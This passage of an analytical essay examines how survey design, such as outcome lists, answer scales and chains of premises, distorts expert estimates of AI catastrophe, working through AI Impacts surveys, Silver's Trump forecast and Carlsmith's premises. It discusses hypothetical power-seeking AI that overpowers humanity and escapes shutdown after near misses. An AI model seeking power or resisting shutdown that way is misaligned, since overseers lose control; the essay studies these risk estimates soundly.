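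The same pull would make the most worried researchers look less worried. Suppose someone believes the worst outcome has a 60 percent probability and the other four have 10 percent each. With a λ of 0.6, the version of the model that gives every entry a weight predicts they would answer 42 percent for the worst outcome.

Experienced researchers may be less influenced by the list, but the evidence is mixed. Among all participants, 57.8 percent gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 5 percent, compared with 48 percent of those who had worked in their field for 20 years or more. But among researchers with more than 10,000 citations, the share was 56.3 percent, close to that of the whole group. People who entered the field decades ago may also just have different views about AI.

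### The direct questions

At the end of the survey, each researcher answered one of three direct questions, assigned at random. The basic question was how likely it is that progress in AI will one day wipe out humanity or cause "similarly permanent and severe" disempowerment. The second was how likely "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" is to cause the same result. The third was the basic question with a 100-year limit. All three are case questions, so their ignorance prior is 1/2.

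| Question in the 2023 survey | Ignorance prior | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" on the list of five | 20% | 9% | 5% |
| Direct question, basic version | 50% | 16.2% | 5% |
| Direct question, inability to control AI | 50% | 19.4% | 10% |
| Direct question, within 100 years | 50% | 14.4% | 5% |

The averages for the direct questions are 1.6 to 2.2 times the average on the list. Partition dependence predicts a difference in this direction.

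Logically, the list should have produced the higher number. Researchers answering it had to assume that HLMI would exist, while the direct questions allowed for the possibility that it never will. "Extremely bad" also seems broader than extinction or permanent disempowerment. Someone could still consistently give a higher number to the direct questions, because AI might cause a catastrophe before it can do every task, and some people may not think disempowerment would be extremely bad. But these exceptions seem unlikely to explain the whole difference.

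The medians are weaker evidence of an effect, as two of the three direct questions had the same median as the list. AI Impacts argues in its *FAQ* that the finding of at least a 5 percent chance of something like extinction is therefore robust to changes in the question, which is a fair claim about the typical researcher. But medians can hide a shift when most people answer in round numbers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper about the survey, reports in a passage quoted by IFLScience that 38 percent of researchers gave the worst outcome on the list at least 10 percent, while between 41.2 and 51.4 percent gave more than 10 percent on the direct questions.

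These results don't give a precise estimate of λ in the log-odds formula. If the partition caused the whole difference, the averages would imply a λ between 0.36 and 0.62, depending on which direct question is compared with the list. The medians would imply a λ of 0.46 for the question about controlling AI and a λ of 1 for the other two, which means the partition had no effect.

The difference has other possible explanations, including wording. Answers to the direct questions differ even though the questions have the same ignorance prior. A catastrophe caused by humans failing to control advanced AI is also a catastrophe caused by AI advances, so the question about control should get an answer no higher than the basic version. Its average answer was about three points higher. Wording can evidently move these answers by several points without any change in the partition.

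The order of the questions may matter too. The direct question came last, and by then about half of the researchers had probably read the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a capable AI system could do great harm by pursuing slightly wrong goals. That could have made extinction seem more likely to them than when they filled in the list. But the researchers had already given a number for "extremely bad" outcomes, and anyone who wanted to look consistent would have stayed near it, which would make the difference between the two answers smaller.

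There is also no clear sign that people who knew less leaned more toward 1/2. In AI Impacts' separate analysis of researchers who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the median answer to the extinction questions was 5 percent, the same as for all respondents. Those who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. If both groups had held the same belief, the people who had thought less should have been pulled more strongly toward 1/2 and given higher answers. But the groups probably held different beliefs, because people who are worried about AI have more reason to think about it.

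### The latest survey

AI Impacts collected its most recent answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The Hungarian news article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio.hu, 2026) reports that the final analysis included 1,580 researchers. The average answer to the basic extinction question was 18.3 percent and the median was 10 percent, twice the 2023 median.

That doubling of the median makes the change look bigger than it was, because the average rose by only about two points. Across the three versions of the question, 51 percent of researchers gave at least 10 percent. Many people answer exactly 5 or 10, so the median stays at 5 until slightly more than half of researchers answer at least 10, and then it jumps to 10.

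Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers answered 1 percent or less and a quarter answered 25 percent or more. He takes this as a sign that the field can't agree on anything. Partition dependence doesn't explain that disagreement, because a pull toward 1/2 makes people's answers more alike than their beliefs are. If that pull affected the answers, the researchers disagreed even more than their answers suggest.

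### What another list might have produced

AI Impacts could reasonably have chosen a different list. Suppose a researcher believes that the five outcomes, from best to worst, have probabilities of 20, 30, 25, 20 and 5 percent. The table shows how this researcher would answer if their λ were 0.6 and each split divided an outcome into two equally likely parts.

| Form of the question | Ignorance prior for the worst outcome | Answer for the worst outcome |
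|---|---|---|
| Seven outcomes, with each good outcome split in two | 1/7 | 7.8% |
| The original five outcomes | 1/5 | 9.0% |
| Six outcomes, with the worst split in two | 1/3 | 11.5% |
| Five outcomes, with the good ones merged and the worst split in two | 2/5 | 12.9% |
| The worst outcome, yes or no | 1/2 | 14.6% |

Any of these lists would look normal in a survey. A safety researcher might list extinction and permanent disempowerment separately, while an economist might list several kinds of prosperity. Both would be asking about the same future, but the safety researcher would report a higher chance of disaster.

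The invented researcher's answers for the original list and the yes-or-no question, 9.0 and 14.6 percent, are close to some of the averages in the 2023 survey. Two averages are easy to match when both the belief and λ can be chosen freely, so this isn't evidence that the model is right. But the calculation shows that a moderate pull would be enough to produce a difference like the one AI Impacts found.

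Some lists of AI risks aren't partitions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks, including cyberattacks, unemployment and the centralization of power. They judged that, if the world carried on as usual, 18 of the 24 had more than a 10 percent probability of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

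These categories overlap (a cyberattack could also help someone centralize power, for example), so there is no ignorance prior of 1/24 for each. But the length of the list still affects how alarming the results look. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a probability of exactly 10 percent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be about 85 percent. If they were 18 descriptions of the same few disasters, the chance could be little more than 10 percent. A reader who sees only the separate numbers can't tell which case is closer to what the experts believe.

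### Slow, moderate or rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, regularly surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members include AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and forecasters with good records. One question asks for the probabilities of three scenarios: slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Each has an ignorance prior of 1/3.

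If a panelist believes that rapid progress has a 10 percent probability, moderate progress 50 percent and slow progress 40 percent, then with a λ of 0.6 they would give rapid progress about 17 percent. If the survey divided the rapid scenario into two equally likely parts, "rapid" and "extremely rapid", the same person would give the two parts a total of about 21 percent.

As with the five outcomes, partition dependence would pull answers toward an equal share, which is one third for a list of three scenarios. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasts the panel with people like Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who predicted AI systems better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. If a panelist gives rapid progress less than a third, the list can't be the reason, because it would push that answer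 up and make the panelist's doubts look weaker than they are. The list would lower an answer above a third.

The pull could also create false differences between experts and the public. Suppose both groups hold the beliefs in the example above, but experts have a λ of 0.8 and the public has a λ of 0.5, because most people know less about AI. Experts would give rapid progress about 13 percent and the public about 19 percent, so the public would seem to expect faster progress. It is harder to guess λ for superforecasters, who are practiced at thinking about probabilities but often know less about AI than the specialists do.

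Portfolio.hu reports that the public expected less progress than the experts in 71 percent of LEAP's forecasts. The experts expected generative AI to assist with 18 percent of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate was 10 percent. If the public also thinks that rapid progress is less likely, the pull toward a third would make the two groups' answers differ less than their beliefs do. The question about working hours can't be used to check this, because it asks for a quantity rather than probabilities over a list.

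LEAP also asks case questions, and the answers suggest that experts don't all default to 1/2. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes one about whether, by 2040, AI will solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts gave 81 percent, and another quarter gave only 30 percent. A pull toward 1/2 could still have brought their answers closer together.

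The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the panel also gave timelines for the rapid scenario in its spring 2026 survey. Asking when something will happen avoids the three-way list but has other problems.

### Dates and response scales

AI Impacts asks about the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in two ways. Half of the researchers who get the question give the probability that HLMI will exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half give the years by which they think the probability will reach 10, 50 and 90 percent.

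The ignorance priors in the first version aren't obvious. A researcher might see three separate yes-or-no questions, each with an ignorance prior of 1/2. Or they might see four periods in which HLMI could arrive: the first 10 years, the next 10, the 20 after that, or later (if ever). An even split over those periods would give probabilities of 25, 50 and 75 percent for HLMI by the three dates. The second version doesn't divide up the future this way.

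AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers and averages the curves from both versions to get a single forecast. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting and combining the curves requires several judgment calls. The published date for a 50 percent chance of HLMI therefore depends on those judgments as well as on what researchers believe.

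A much larger effect appears when AI Impacts asks other researchers about *full automation of labor*, meaning that machines could be built to perform any occupation better and more cheaply than people. In 2023, the forecast gave a 50 percent chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. In the latest survey, the dates were 2042 and 2098. Machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, so full automation should be possible no later than HLMI.

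Portfolio.hu reports that the people who ran the survey aren't sure why the difference is so large, though the definitions and the wording may both contribute. "All occupations" may make people think of particular jobs that seem hard to automate, while "every task" stays abstract. That would be closer to unpacking than to partition dependence. Neither question lists rival outcomes, so a change in the ignorance prior can't explain the gap of more than half a century.

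The answer format can have an even larger effect. AI Impacts discusses a 2023 experiment in which Karger and colleagues gave some people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them for probabilities in the form "1 in X". These people gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower than other respondents did, which is roughly the difference between 5 percent and 1 in 20 million.

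Partition dependence can't explain why an answer became a million times smaller, because the question has the same two outcomes, extinction or no extinction, however people write the number. Under the log-odds formula with a λ of 0.6, a drop that large would take a list of about a quadrillion categories. The experiment also changed the examples along with the format, so the examples may have mattered as much.

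AI Impacts doubts that the result undermines its own survey. Someone who believed the probability was 0.0001 percent, but felt they had to write a whole number, would presumably write 0 or 1 rather than 5. AI Impacts also knew of only one instance of the effect, and the smaller answers weren't necessarily more accurate. The whole-number argument is a good defense of the 5 percent median, but someone who would write 5 percent on one form and 1 in 20 million on another doesn't have a firm belief about the probability.

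AI Impacts also asked researchers to judge the argument that AI systems doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. They chose from five ranges of probability, from "quite unlikely (0–20%)" to "quite likely (81–100%)". Of the 299 who answered, 23 percent chose the lowest range, and 24 percent chose each of the next two.

This scale resembles a partition, but of possible answers rather than possible events. If people treat the middle of a scale as typical, as in Schwarz's television study, this one would draw them toward an even chance. A scale with ranges of under 1 percent, 1 to 5, 5 to 20, 20 to 50 and over 50 would draw them toward a much lower probability. On the actual scale, someone who thinks the argument has a 1 percent chance of being right would also choose the same lowest range as someone who thinks it has a 20 percent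 chance.

### Testing the list itself

To find out whether a list of outcomes steers the answers, researchers would have to give different lists to randomly assigned groups. The groups would then have similar beliefs, so if only the lists differed, a reliable gap between their answers would have to come from the lists.

One group could see the five outcomes from the AI Impacts survey, and another only two, "extremely bad" and "anything better". Both groups would assume that HLMI exists and answer at the same point in the survey. If the list had no influence, their average probabilities for "extremely bad" should be about the same. The invented researcher who believes the probability is 5 percent would answer 9.0 percent in the first group and 14.6 percent in the second.

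If answers had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, which is only a guess, this experiment would need about 110 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. The 2023 survey had more than 2,700 responses to its list question.

But with only two outcomes and no "on balance bad" on the list, some people might count a moderately bad future as "extremely bad", and their answers would go up because the category had become broader. Replacing "extremely bad" with a precisely defined event, such as the death of all humans, could prevent this.

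A survey could also split only the good outcomes, which wouldn't remind anyone of new disasters. The model predicts a drop from 9.0 to only 7.8 percent in that case, and detecting it would take about 2,600 people in each group. This cleaner comparison would therefore need a far larger survey, unless the writer split the good outcomes much more finely.

AI Impacts randomizes many features of its survey, including the wording of the extinction question and whether it asks about tasks or occupations, but in 2023 it gave everyone the same list of five outcomes. It is unclear whether anyone else has randomized such a list in a survey about AI, so the claim that these lists steer experts' answers rests on experiments about other subjects and on comparisons that have several possible explanations.

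## What happens when a risk is split into a chain of premises?

Adding a premise to a chain multiplies the result by another probability, whereas adding a category to a list of outcomes divides the same 100 percent into more parts. Small distortions in the answers about each premise can therefore build up into a large one in the result. Each premise is either true or false, so it is natural to ask about it in a yes-or-no question, which has an ignorance prior of 1/2. People who lean toward 1/2 will then do so for every premise, and the final number will depend on how many premises the writer chose.

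The calculations below apply the log-odds formula to such questions, again with λ = 0.6. They show only what the formula implies and aren't evidence that people answer premise chains this way.

### Six premises at 90 percent

Suppose an analyst splits the risk of an AI catastrophe into six premises, including that companies build systems more capable than people and that some of those systems pursue goals nobody intended. A specialist gives each premise a 90 percent probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The implied probability that all six are true is 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent.

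The odds of each premise are 9 to 1. The formula turns them into about 3.74 to 1, so the specialist answers 79 percent for each of the six premises. Multiplying those answers gives 24 percent, less than half of the 53 percent that the specialist believes.

The analyst could have grouped the same six premises into three pairs or two sets of three, or split each one into two. The table shows what the specialist would answer in each case.

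| Number of premises | Belief in each | Answer to each | Product of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (a direct estimate) | 53.1% | 51.9% | 51.9% |
| Two | 72.9% | 64.4% | 41.5% |
| Three | 81.0% | 70.5% | 35.0% |
| Six | 90.0% | 78.9% | 24.1% |
| Twelve | 94.9% | 85.2% | 14.6% |

The specialist's beliefs imply 53 percent in every row. The direct question does well here because 53 percent is so close to 1/2 that the distortion is small. A higher λ reduces the error in the chain but doesn't remove it. With a λ of 0.9, the six premises would still give 46 percent.

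### Why splitting a premise never raises the result

Whatever a person's beliefs, splitting a premise in two under the formula can lower the final answer or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. The proof is derived here from the formula and doesn't come from a published paper.

Let a be the odds against the first premise, and b the odds against the second if the first is true. For a premise with a probability of 90 percent, the odds against are 10/90, or 1/9. A premise with odds against of a has a probability of 1/(1 + a), so the probability that both are true is

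1 / ((1 + a)(1 + b)).

The odds against both being true are (1 + a)(1 + b) − 1, which equals a + b + ab.

When the ignorance prior is 1/2, the formula simply raises the odds to the power λ. If one question covers both premises, the odds against in the answer are therefore

(a + b + ab)^λ.

If there are two questions, the odds against in the answers are a^λ and b^λ. Multiplying the two answers gives a probability with odds against of

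a^λ + b^λ + (ab)^λ.

This is never smaller than the figure for one question. To see why, divide a, b and ab by their total, which gives three fractions that add up to 1. Raising a fraction to a power between 0 and 1 makes it larger or leaves it the same, so after that step the three add up to at least 1. Multiplying everything by the total raised to the power λ gives

a^λ + b^λ + (ab)^λ ≥ (a + b + ab)^λ.

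Higher odds against mean a lower probability, so asking two questions never produces a higher probability than asking one. The results are equal only if λ is 1 or the person is already certain about one of the premises. An analyst can build a longer chain by splitting one premise at a time. Each split doesn't change the other answers, so the result holds for any number of premises.

The proof assumes that every question has an ignorance prior of 1/2, that λ is the same throughout, and that people's belief about the whole equals the product of their beliefs about the parts.

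### Chains for survival and for unlikely events

A writer can also reverse the chain by listing six things that must all go right for humanity to survive. If a second specialist believes that each has a 90 percent probability, survival has a probability of 53 percent and the risk of catastrophe is 47 percent. But the specialist's stated answers would multiply to only 24 percent for survival, or a 76 percent risk. The second specialist thinks a catastrophe is slightly less likely than the first one does, but reports a risk more than three times as high.

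Max Harms, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, gives an extreme example of such a chain. To survive superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) for a century, humanity has to survive it every year. Someone who feels that a 99 percent chance of survival is reasonable for each year ends up with a 63 percent chance of catastrophe over the century. Under the formula, someone who believes the yearly risk is much lower could end up with an even higher total. A risk of 0.1 percent a year comes to 9.5 percent over a century, but a person who believes this and has a λ of 0.6 would answer 1.6 percent for each year, which comes to 79 percent.

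Chains don't always make an estimate worse. Suppose someone believes that two premises have a probability of 20 percent each, which implies 4 percent for both. If they would answer about 30 percent to each question, multiplying those answers gives 9 percent. Asked directly whether both are true, they would answer 13 percent. The chain's estimate is lower, as the proof requires, and in this case it is closer to the 4 percent implied by their beliefs.

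If the analyst split the same 4 percent belief evenly into more premises, the chain would give 6.5 percent with three, 3.6 percent with five and 1.2 percent with ten. Five premises come closest to 4 percent because each then has a probability of about 53 percent, so leaning toward 1/2 barely changes the answers. People's answers are too low for premises likelier than 1/2 and too high for less likely ones. The separate premises are therefore a better guide than the final number to whether a chain's result is too high or too low.

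### The case for splitting

People may well know more about the parts of a risk than about the whole. A computer engineer, for example, may know a lot about the cost of chips but have no useful opinion about the overall risk of catastrophe. In that case λ is higher for the parts, since Fox and Clemen found that partition dependence shrinks as knowledge grows.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) makes splitting a risk into steps a fundamental principle. It recommends breaking a complex scenario into steps that assessors can turn into specific questions, then writing down the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. Even if the final number is no better, this helps two people who disagree find the step they disagree about.

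Splitting works well in advertising, where companies often want to know what share of the people who see an advertisement will buy the product. They estimate the share who get through each step, which the blogger Jeff Kaufman says in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* does a lot better than guessing the overall rate. But a company can usually count how many people clicked on an advertisement last month, so λ should be close to 1, while there is nothing comparable to count for an AI catastrophe.

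How much λ has to rise depends on the number of premises and their probabilities. With six premises at 90 percent each, λ for each premise would have to be about 0.98 for the chain to be as accurate as a direct question with a λ of 0.6. With two premises at 20 percent each, the chain is more accurate even if λ stays at 0.6.

This comparison favors the direct question because it assumes that people multiply the probabilities correctly in their heads. Suppose the specialist instead feels that the whole catastrophe is as likely as a typical premise, 90 percent. The direct answer would then be 79 percent, 26 points above what the separate beliefs imply. The chain's answer of 24 percent is 29 points below what they imply, so the two answers would be about equally inaccurate.

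### Nate Silver's six stages

The best-known argument against such chains began with a forecast from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. He reasoned that Trump had to get through six stages, which Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists as "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". Silver gave him at best a 50 percent chance at each, and 0.5⁶ is about 1.6 percent.

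By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's method would have given him a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at about 75 percent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for many years, cited this case in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. He argued that people can make almost anything look improbable by listing enough stages, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying them. He recommended not reasoning this way at all.

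Trump's victory doesn't by itself prove that 2 percent was wrong, because events with a 2 percent probability sometimes happen. Arbital accepts that a low estimate in advance may have been reasonable and objects mainly to the 25 percent for the last two stages.

Silver later admitted a big mistake but explained it differently. According to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, he thought the main problem was probably that his early forecasts were "educated guesses" and didn't come from a statistical model. *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, quotes him as saying that 10 or 15 percent would have been entirely appropriate. Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* calls the six stages a wrong path that Silver's website had committed itself to.

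But Silver soon moved away from the original calculation. Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* (2016) quotes his later estimates, which rose to 5 percent in September, about 7 percent in early December and 12 to 13 percent in early January. Iowa hadn't voted yet, so at least four stages remained. At 50 percent each, they would have given Trump about a 6 percent chance, half of Silver's estimate at the time.

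Yudkowsky gives three explanations for why chains of premises produce inaccurate estimates. People give probabilities too close to the middle, don't fully account for the earlier premises, and leave out other routes to the same outcome. Only the first explanation resembles partition dependence.

If people are pulled toward 1/2, Yudkowsky is right that adding enough stages can bring a chain's answer arbitrarily close to zero. Under the formula, this happens with any λ below 1. The specialist who believes the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent would give an answer of about 0.9 percent if an analyst split the risk into a hundred equal premises.

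But a pull of ordinary strength doesn't explain Silver's 25 percent. Yudkowsky suggests that the market's estimate for the last two stages corresponds to roughly 90 percent for one and 80 percent for the other. A person who believed those numbers and had a λ of 0.6 would answer 79 and 70 percent, which multiply to 55 percent. To answer 25 percent, that person would need a λ of zero. Silver's use of 50 percent for every stage does look like a default, but he may have believed that figure was about right.

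### Too little learning from earlier premises

In a correct chain, each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true. If a candidate has survived four difficult stages, he is probably stronger than he looked at the start, which improves his chances in the fifth. Someone who multiplies the probabilities each stage seemed to have at the start will get a result that is too low.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. A forecaster thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a candidate is strong and would pass any stage with a probability of 95 percent. Otherwise he is weak and would pass any stage with a probability of 45 percent. Before the race starts, the candidate has a 50 percent chance of passing any particular stage, because

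0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.5.

Multiplying 50 percent six times gives 1.6 percent. The correct probability of passing all six is

0.1 × 0.95⁶ + 0.9 × 0.45⁶ = 0.081,

or 8.1 percent, five times as high. After the candidate has passed four stages, the probability that he is strong has risen from 10 to 69 percent, and his chance of passing the last two is 68 percent, not 25. These numbers are fairly close to the market's estimate and to Silver's own later view of what he should have said. The forecaster in this example has no pull toward 1/2 at all, so better conditioning alone could have fixed most of the problem.

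Yudkowsky points out that even people who know they should condition on earlier stages find it hard to do so fully. Imagining that Trump has won four stages doesn't change someone's opinion of him as much as watching him win them.

This problem differs from a pull toward 1/2 and would need a different remedy. Rewording a question might weaken the pull, but it wouldn't help someone who hasn't worked out what the earlier premises imply. Taking account of earlier premises also doesn't always raise the later probabilities. For example, if a very capable AI exists, strict regulation might be more likely, which would lower the probability of a later premise that companies deploy the AI freely.

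### Routes left out of the chain

A chain gives the probability that every premise is true and the outcome follows. If the outcome could also happen some other way, the full probability is

P(outcome) = P(outcome through the chain) + P(outcome by any other route).

Silver's sixth stage may be an example. Arbital notes that Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a fight at the convention, so he never needed the sixth. Without that stage, Silver's calculation would have given about 3 percent. Yudkowsky wrote in his original post that omitted routes did not play a critical role in Silver's forecast, which seems fair, since 3 percent would not have been much better.

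*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) analyzes how a specified catastrophe caused by AI could lead to a permanent disaster for humanity. It then adds a separate term for routes to permanent disaster that don't involve that catastrophe, such as people gradually losing control.

The extra term matters most when the chain gives a very low probability. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) makes a similar point about arguments that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, was safe. The risk of disaster includes the probability that the safety argument is wrong multiplied by the probability of disaster if it is wrong. If the most anyone would accept was 1,000 expected deaths, and the argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the probability of disaster if it was wrong would still have to be below 0.15 percent.

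Suppose a chain of premises gives a 1 percent risk of an AI catastrophe, but there is a 10 percent chance that the chain misses something important, in which case the risk is 10 percent. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 1 percent plus 0.1 × 10 percent, or 1.9 percent, and more than half of that comes from the possibility that the chain misses something.

The obvious solution, listing the other routes and asking about each, can produce the opposite error. Pessimists can inflate a risk by listing many routes to disaster, just as optimists can shrink it by listing many premises. Suppose a specialist thinks a catastrophe could happen in six mutually exclusive ways, each with a probability of 2 percent, for a total of 12 percent. Asked six yes-or-no questions, a specialist with a λ of 0.6 would answer about 8.8 percent to each, for a total of 53 percent. The same specialist would answer 23 percent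 to a single question about all six.

Kaufman gives a simpler case of the same inconsistency. Someone might say there is a 50 percent chance of war, a 50 percent chance of war with Russia, and a 50 percent chance of war with China. Unless they expect any war to involve both countries, the first probability should be higher or the other two should be lower.

### Is it a fallacy?

Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, so "fallacy" can only refer to how people use the method. Some commenters on Yudkowsky's post complain that the name makes it too easy to dismiss a calculation just because it has several stages. Critics should have to say which probability is wrong or which route is missing. One commenter quotes a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that the best forecasters there used the method all the time.

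Yudkowsky's other example was a post by Kaufman about *cryonics*, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Kaufman had listed what could go wrong and multiplied together the chances of avoiding each problem. Yudkowsky called this an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of the fallacy.

Kaufman replied that he had explained in a footnote that every probability was conditional on the earlier steps. He had also considered physically reviving the frozen body instead of scanning the brain, and thought this had less than a 0.1 percent chance of working. He had wanted cryonics to work and had decided beforehand what probability would persuade him to sign up, so he wasn't looking for reasons to reject it.

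But Kaufman agreed that it is very hard to imagine the earlier steps succeeding and fully absorb what that would mean. He also admitted a mistake in his first version, where several categories for "other" problems together implied a 75 percent chance that cryonics would fail for some reason not on the list. These categories accounted for much of the estimated chance of failure, and he reduced them in a later version.

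Kaufman noted that Yudkowsky had offered only two examples of the method failing, and that it would take many more to tell whether it usually helps or hurts. Kaufman's own evidence comes from advertising, where people can easily measure each step. Neither had a record of how a large number of chains turned out.

A chain can also have too few premises. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that an AI that seeks power won't necessarily gain or keep it, especially on a large scale. If a single premise covered both seeking power and succeeding, people could easily overlook the chance that the AI tries and fails.

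Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) addressed the objection directly in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*. They estimated the probability that, by 2043, AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They multiplied ten probabilities, ranging from 16 percent for a sufficient fall in computing costs to 95 percent for avoiding a severe depression, and got 0.4 percent. The judges of the contest they entered had given estimates of roughly 10 to 45 percent.

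They acknowledged that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". The steps would have to average about 79 percent each to reach even 10 percent overall. They checked whether they had left out any routes to such AI, and argued that their steps were general enough to cover many kinds. They also checked that each probability assumed the earlier steps had succeeded, and believed they had adjusted for this properly. For instance, they said they had assumed that a world close to such AI would build chip factories much faster but face a greater risk of war.

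They didn't check for a pull toward 1/2, but running the formula backward shows how much difference one might make. If all ten numbers were answers from someone with a λ of 0.6, the beliefs behind them would imply a total of about 0.2 percent. This is lower than 0.4 percent because the 16 percent answer would come from a belief of only 6 percent. But that answer came from a more detailed calculation, so it may not have been pulled at all. Leaving it at 16 percent and correcting the other nine gives 0.6 percent. Both totals are below 1 percent, so anyone who thinks the total is far too low would need to find a fault in the conditioning, the routes or the estimates themselves.

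### Bentham's Bulldog's five stages

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and gave his own estimate of the risk, based on five ways humanity could avoid that outcome.

| What could prevent the catastrophe | Chance that it does | Chance that it doesn't |
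|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent AI that acts on its own | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes the AI safe | 70% | 30% |
| Better safety methods work | 70% | 30% |
| A near miss leads people to shut it down | 60% | 40% |
| The AI isn't able to overpower humanity | 20% | 80% |

The numbers in the last column multiply to 2.6 percent. Bentham's Bulldog expected to be accused of the multiple-stage fallacy. He said he had explicitly assumed that the earlier safeguards failed, and that the remaining ones still seemed to have a good chance of working. He also pointed out that people make the opposite mistake when they forget to multiply all the probabilities an argument depends on.

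Harms replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that saying one has conditioned on earlier stages isn't the same as doing it. Several of Bentham's Bulldog's reasons for expecting better safety methods to work, such as using training to direct an AI's motives, relied on forms of the training that would already have failed by that stage. Harms also asked why these were two separate stages. A single stage would need a 91 percent chance of success to give the same result as two stages at 70 percent each, and 91 percent sounds much more confident.

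The boundary between those two stages was unclear as well. Bentham's Bulldog had described the ordinary training as RLHF, a method in which people rate an AI's answers. Harms took this literally, but a commenter argued that it stood for current safety methods in general. Harms accepted that part of his criticism might not apply in that case. If the term is read that broadly, less remains for the next stage to add.

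This objection could double or triple the estimate. If the failure of ordinary training showed that the problem was hard, the chance that better methods also fail might be 60 percent instead of 30, which would raise the estimate from 2.6 percent to 5.2 percent. If the chance of not shutting the AI down were also 60 percent, the estimate would be 7.8 percent.

Harms also argued that the chain left out other routes, including a single rogue AI among many safe ones and a gradual loss of human control. Bentham's Bulldog had separately given misuse by people a probability of 8 percent, about three times the result of the whole chain.

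Harms then applied the method to the fourth row. For a near miss to save humanity, the AI has to do something scary, and people have to notice, band together to stop it, win, and ban the technology more or less permanently. If each of those five steps has an 80 percent chance, the probability of all five is 33 percent, compared with 60 percent in the table. Using 33 percent would raise the overall estimate to 4.4 percent. A commenter replied that if a catastrophe needs many things to go wrong, any one of them going right is enough to prevent it. Both points are sound, since each way of preventing the catastrophe may itself depend on several steps.

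Harms says the estimate suffers from all three of Yudkowsky's problems, including the preference for middling probabilities. The formula suggests that this last problem would have raised the estimate here, not lowered it. Three of the five chances in the last column are below 1/2, and a pull toward 1/2 would have raised them by more than it lowered the other two. With a λ of 0.6, the beliefs behind the answers would imply a risk of 1.1 percent. The same person would answer about 6.5 percent to a direct question, so the chain would have given a lower number, much closer to the belief.

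## What do the existing premise-by-premise AI risk surveys show?

Joe Carlsmith divided the risk of an AI catastrophe into six premises in 2021, and more than 30 other people have since given probabilities for the same argument. If people's answers lean toward 1/2, multiplying the probabilities of several premises should give a lower result than asking a single question about the same outcome, and using more premises should lower the result further. The answers allow a rough check of both predictions, although nobody collected them for that purpose.

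### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith asked whether AI systems would permanently take power away from humanity by 2070. He had in mind systems that make and carry out plans, understand what power over people would let them do, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion. The table calls these systems "powerful agents". Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

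| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build powerful agents | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Agents that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than agents that will, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some agents in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
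| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith described these numbers as unstable. His central estimate varied between about 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood, and his lowest and highest guesses for the premises gave totals of about 0.1 and 40 percent. He also thought the total should be a percentage point or two higher to cover scenarios that didn't quite fit the premises.

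By May 2022, he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent, though the report still gives the original six numbers. He had told one reviewer that he was thinking of revising the fifth, because an AI that can do a trillion dollars of damage may well be able to go further. Raising that number from 40 to 80 percent would by itself bring the overall estimate to 10.3 percent.

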